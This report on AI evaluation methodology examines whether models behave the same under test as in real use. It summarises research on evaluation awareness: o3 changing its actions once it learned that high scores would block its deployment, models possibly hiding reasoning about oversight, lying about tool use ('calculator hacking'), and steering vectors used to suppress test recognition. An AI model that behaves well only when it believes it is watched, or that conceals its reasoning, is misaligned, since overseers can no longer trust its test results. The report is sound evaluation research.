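Keeping items private prevents most accidental memorisation, though a developer that runs the model on its own servers still receives every prompt. Privacy doesn't prevent adaptive reuse, since the guessing attack needs only scores. It also makes faulty items harder to find, because outside researchers can't spot tests that reject correct solutions. Nor can they check whether the items resemble real use.

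Replacing the items regularly deals with both memorisation and adaptation, but it takes many new prompts. Suppose the company changes its assistant every month and wants the margin to hold for all 1,200 of the year's rates at once. If it splits its 10,000 prompts into 12 monthly sets, each set has 833 prompts and the margin is 8 points. Keeping the margin at 5 points takes about 2,160 new prompts a month, or nearly 26,000 a year. The company must also run the previous version of the assistant on each new set to tell whether a change in the score comes from the assistant or the new prompts.

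The cost of replacing used test items depends heavily on the kind of item. A company with users can draw new prompts from its logs every day, so it pays mainly for grading. Experts may need hours or days to write one realistic agent task and check its tests, so discarding the task after a month would be wasteful. The company can instead move used items into the development set, where engineers can study the failures, or publish them so that outsiders can look for faults. It should still keep some unused items for the release decision and reveal only whether each candidate passes.

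## Whether a model behaves under test as it does in use

Even with fresh, unpublished prompts, every sampling guarantee depends on the assistant answering a test prompt as it would answer the same prompt from a user. Suppose the assistant omits a necessary dose warning in 5% of its answers to users, but never when a prompt arrives without an account history, as all the company's test prompts do. The company could draw 10,000 prompts at random from real use, find no missing warnings and conclude that the rate is below 0.03%. That conclusion would hold only for tests, and testing ten million prompts in the same way would not reveal the 5% rate in use.

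Evaluation awareness means that a model behaves differently when there are signs that it is being tested. Many researchers also use the term for a model that recognises a test without acting differently, because recognition is easier to measure.

### What passing a test can identify

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, works out what a test can establish about a model that may respond to such signs. An evaluation regime is a testing protocol under which only a finite set of exchanges can occur. A hypothesis describes how a model would behave in every possible exchange, in the test or outside it. It assigns a probability to each response, given the conversation so far and a signal correlated with testing, such as an exam-like format or a missing account history. The model need not understand what the signal means. A hypothesis is verifiable if no other hypothesis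 assigns the same probabilities to all possible test results.

The result has three assumptions. The evaluator observes only a finite set of exchanges, the range of hypotheses includes some in which behaviour depends on the signal, and two hypotheses, A and B, agree on every exchange in the test but differ elsewhere. The argument then goes as follows:

1. The probability of any test exchange depends on the evaluator's prompts and the model's responses, averaged over the signals that occur during testing.
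2. The prompts follow the same protocol whether A or B is true, and A and B give the same probabilities for the responses.
3. Every exchange, and so every possible set of test results, is therefore equally likely under A and B.
4. Any rule that judges the model from these results will return "safe" equally often for A and B.

A pass therefore shows only that a model behaves well under this test, as both A and B do. More results from the same protocol can't distinguish them.

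The third assumption contains most of the conclusion, and the proof would work without any signal, because two models that differ only on untested prompts also pass the same tests. Testing on prompts drawn at random from real use solves that simpler problem, since the results bound how often the assistant can fail on untested prompts. But random sampling isn't enough when there is a signal, because the assistant can then answer the same prompt one way in the test and another way in use.

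Santos-Grueiro also derives a limit that helps evaluators. If the signal carries little information about whether a conversation is a test, behaviour can't differ much between the two settings. For any property,

difference between its rates in test and in use ≤ √(2I),

where I is the information, in natural-logarithm units, that the model's input gives about which setting it is in. The limit is 2 percentage points when I is 0.0002.

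This limit also has a version that is easier to apply. Suppose an assistant fails on 5% of test prompts and 15% of real ones. Given an even mix of the two, someone who guesses "real" after each failure and "test" otherwise will be right 55% of the time. So if even the best possible method of telling test prompts from real ones is right only 51% of the time on such a mix, the two failure rates can differ by at most 2 percentage points.

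### From possible to likely

Santos-Grueiro demonstrates that a small language model can behave differently when signs of evaluation are explicit than when they are less obvious. This shows that models whose behaviour depends on signs of testing can exist, but not how common they are.

Suppose the company is initially 80% confident that its assistant is acceptable, and sees a 19% chance that it fails openly and a 1% chance that it fails only outside tests. A long clean run practically rules out open failure. That leaves a 98.8% chance that the assistant is acceptable and a 1.2% chance that it fails only outside tests. Repeating the test can't reduce that 1.2%, because either kind of assistant would pass again.

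### When a model recognises some of the items

A model may recognise only some test items. Suppose the company's assistant recognises 20% of the 10,000 items and behaves perfectly on those, whatever it would do in use. If all 10,000 answers are free of failures, only the 8,000 answers to unrecognised items are evidence about its behaviour in use. If those items resemble use, and the assistant answers them as it would answer users, the zero-failure bound gives an upper limit of 3/8,000, or about 0.037%, on its failure rate in use.

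| Share of items recognised | Items that provide evidence | Limit on failure rate in use |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10,000 | 0.03% |
| 20% | 8,000 | 0.037% |
| 90% | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 99% | 100 | 3% |
| 100% | 0 | none |

The test is therefore only slightly weaker if the model recognises a fifth of the items, as long as the assumption about the others holds. The company needs about 374 items instead of 299 to show that the failure rate is below 1%.

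The blog post *Deployment Awareness* considers a model that recognises 99% of tests, and argues that evaluation awareness is less dangerous than it seems. The argument is right for common failures but much weaker for rare ones. In a suite of 10,000 items, the model would fail to recognise 100 as tests. If it fails on 10% of the prompts it takes to be real, the chance that it passes all 100 is about 0.003%. If it fails on one in 1,000, the chance is about 90%.

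But the assumption fails if the assistant recognises a particular kind of prompt. Suppose the recognised fifth consists of requests for dangerous advice, which also make up a fifth of real use. The assistant could fail on every such request from a user and still pass the suite, so the limit rises from 0.037% to just over 20%. This is realistic because tests of dangerous conduct often use contrived scenarios that don't look like ordinary requests.

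### How often models recognise tests

Researchers have three ways to detect whether a model recognises a test. They ask the model whether a conversation is a test, read its written reasoning for remarks about testing, or look in its internal values for a difference between tests and ordinary use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) took the last approach, training a simple classifier on the internal values of each of six models. Given one test prompt and one prompt from use, the classifier correctly identified which was the test more than 70% of the time in every model, using the best layer. The models' internal values therefore carry information about the difference, though a model might not use it.

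*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* applied the other two methods to GPT-5.2. A separate copy of the model read each conversation and classified it as real use or an evaluation. Monitors also searched the original model's reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test (a test of whether a model acts as its developer intends) and, more broadly, for "metagaming", or reasoning about how someone might grade or oversee the model.

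| Source of conversations | Classified as evaluation | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed real conversations | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-bench (software tasks) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |

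The bound uses the share of tests that the model recognises as tests, which could be anywhere from about 0% to 100% depending on how recognition is measured. A model can classify an AIME problem as a test when asked, even if it didn't consider whether it was being tested while solving the problem. The classifier relied mostly on obvious features of the format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py.

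Recognition can also increase during training. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, published a study of this in September 2025. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) reports that, while the o3 model was being trained to solve difficult problems, the share of alignment tests in which its reasoning mentioned such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this stage included no alignment training. The share stayed at zero on capability tests. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Apollo researcher Hobbhahn (2025) says that some later alignment training at least doubled recognition.

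Reports on newer models describe the same trend. In a May 2026 assessment listed in Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, Meta's Muse Spark had the highest rate of stated evaluation awareness that Apollo had seen. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 stated such awareness significantly more often than earlier models. Forkast notes that GPT-5.6 Sol's system card reports more metagaming than GPT-5.5's.

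These figures count only what models write down. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that Astra can control its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. So if a future model writes less often that it is being tested, it could be recognizing tests less often or disclosing it less often when it does.

### Whether recognition changes behaviour

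The 2025 study found that o3 behaved differently when it recognised that it was being tested. Hobbhahn reports that removing this awareness increased covert harmful behaviour, and that adding it had the opposite effect. A passing result on those tests would therefore have understated the model's failures in use.

Anthropic found a smaller effect in Claude Opus 4.6. According to the system card quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, suppressing the model's internal representations of evaluation awareness modestly increased some misbehaviour, particularly cooperation with misuse, but had little effect on other tests. Anthropic suggests that the model may be more willing to assist misuse in realistic conditions than its tests indicate. But the model may also recognise misuse partly by considering whether a request is a test, in which case it would do the same with real users.

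Other researchers have found little or no effect. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models' statements that they were being tested had little influence on their behaviour. It also cites Nayan and colleagues, who found that recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it vary independently. Even so, one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

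Recognising a test does not always make a model behave better. OpenAI notes that a model may correctly identify an alignment test but wrongly conclude that the test rewards following every instruction. The suite would then overstate how often the model fails in use. In one of OpenAI's tests, o3 learned that scoring above a threshold would block its deployment. Its reasoning about evaluation increased during training in this version of the test, but not in the version where scoring below the threshold would block deployment. By release, the share of samples with misaligned actions had risen from 1.7% to 10.8%.

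In another test, which gave the model a reason to falsify records, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% between the end of that training stage and release, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI says it can't yet tell whether o3 learned to behave well for the intended reasons or learned not to write down its reasoning about oversight.

### Replaying real conversations

*Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* lists three ways to keep models from recognising tests: make tests resemble deployment, limit what models learn about evaluations in training, and suppress awareness directly. OpenAI takes the first approach by replaying real conversations in simulated deployments. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the replayed conversations as evaluations, almost the same share as for real conversations. If a model recognises that share of tests, 10,000 clean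 answers still give an upper limit of about 0.032% on its failure rate.

OpenAI concludes that models do not seem able to distinguish replayed conversations from real traffic. The comparison supports a narrower conclusion, because the classifier had to tell real use from an evaluation, and similar error rates on that question don't rule out another difference that a model could respond to. GPT-5.2 was also replaying its own conversations, whereas a new model would see earlier turns written by its predecessor and might use them to recognize a replay.

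A separate experiment on coding agents tested this more directly. Letting an unreleased model use tools on live systems would be dangerous, so another language model simulated the tools' replies. GPT-5.4 then saw a real and a simulated ending to the same task and had to pick the real one. With a basic simulator, it wrongly picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to chance, when the simulator could consult the original conversation, a copy of the code, past tool replies and read-only network services.

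If no detector could do better than GPT-5.4, misbehaviour rates in the simulation and in use could differ by at most about 1 percentage point. However, a newer model might detect a difference that GPT-5.4 missed. Even a 1-point margin is too wide for failures that occur in a few answers per 100,000.

### Forecast rates and rates after release

A developer can check directly whether the rates measured before release match those in use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes the most detailed public attempt. The researchers forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour for GPT-5.4 by replaying GPT-5.2 conversations. They then applied the same automated graders to about 700,000 real responses from the second and third weeks after release. They registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. They registered revised forecasts on 20 April,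 after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes.

| Misbehaviour, per 100,000 responses | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

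The first two forecasts were close even though the rates had changed a good deal. The last was too low by a factor of 21. Calculator hacking is when a model uses a browser tool as a calculator but behaves as if it had run a search. The results did not support the main registered hypothesis that the forecasts would be more accurate overall than assuming no change from GPT-5.2 (p = 0.66).

The forecasts were better at predicting whether a rate would rise or fall. Over three releases, 13 rates of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, compared with 7 for a set of prompts chosen because they had made earlier models misbehave.

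If GPT-5.4 had behaved better in replay than in use, the forecasts would tend to be too low. Twelve of the 20 were too low, seven were too high and one matched. If errors were independent and equally likely in either direction, at least 12 of the 19 forecasts that missed would be too low about 18% of the time, so this is only weak evidence of a difference.

To explain the large errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations and compared its rates of each behaviour in the replay with those in use. Most of the largest errors remained, so they came from differences between the replay and production systems rather than changes in what users asked. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the differences came from a technical mismatch that they have since fixed.

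A model whose behaviour depends on whether it is being tested would produce the same pattern, since it would act differently in replay than in use, even on similar conversations. For calculator hacking, a technical fault is the more likely explanation, because the behaviour depends on a tool and GPT-5.2 showed no more signs of knowing it was being tested in replay than in use. Repeating the comparison on the repaired system would help separate the two explanations, because a gap caused by a technical fault should shrink.

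Chance would not hide a large gap between the rates measured before and after release. At 35 cases per 100,000, a sample of 700,000 responses contains about 245 cases, and the standard error is about 6% of the rate. But the two rates can agree and both be too low if the grader misses the same failures in both samples. Agreement also provides little evidence about failures too rare to appear in either sample.

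### Evidence from inside the model

Comparisons after release can't cover dangerous situations that ordinary users rarely create. For these, the company can run its constructed tests twice, once normally and once while suppressing the model's internal representation of being in a test. If the model behaves well because it recognises the test, it should fail more often in the second run. With about 2,300 prompts in each run, the company would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 1% to 2%.

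The experiment needs a positive control, because an unchanged failure rate could mean that the suppression did not work. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* provides one by training a model to behave differently under evaluation, then adding a steering vector (a fixed set of numbers) to its internal values. With the vector added, the model behaved during evaluation as it did in deployment. The method can therefore work on a dependence that was deliberately trained, but one that arises in ordinary training may be harder to find.

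A rise in failures also needs a comparison, since altering a model's internal values can damage its judgement in other ways. The company can make equally large changes in unrelated directions and check whether failures rise as much. Outside auditors need access to the model's internals to do any of this.

The case that testing does not change behaviour would be strong if forecast and actual rates agreed over several releases, and if suppression that worked on a positive control did not change the failure rate on constructed tests. If suppression raises that rate and unrelated changes do not, the company should base its release decision on the higher rate.
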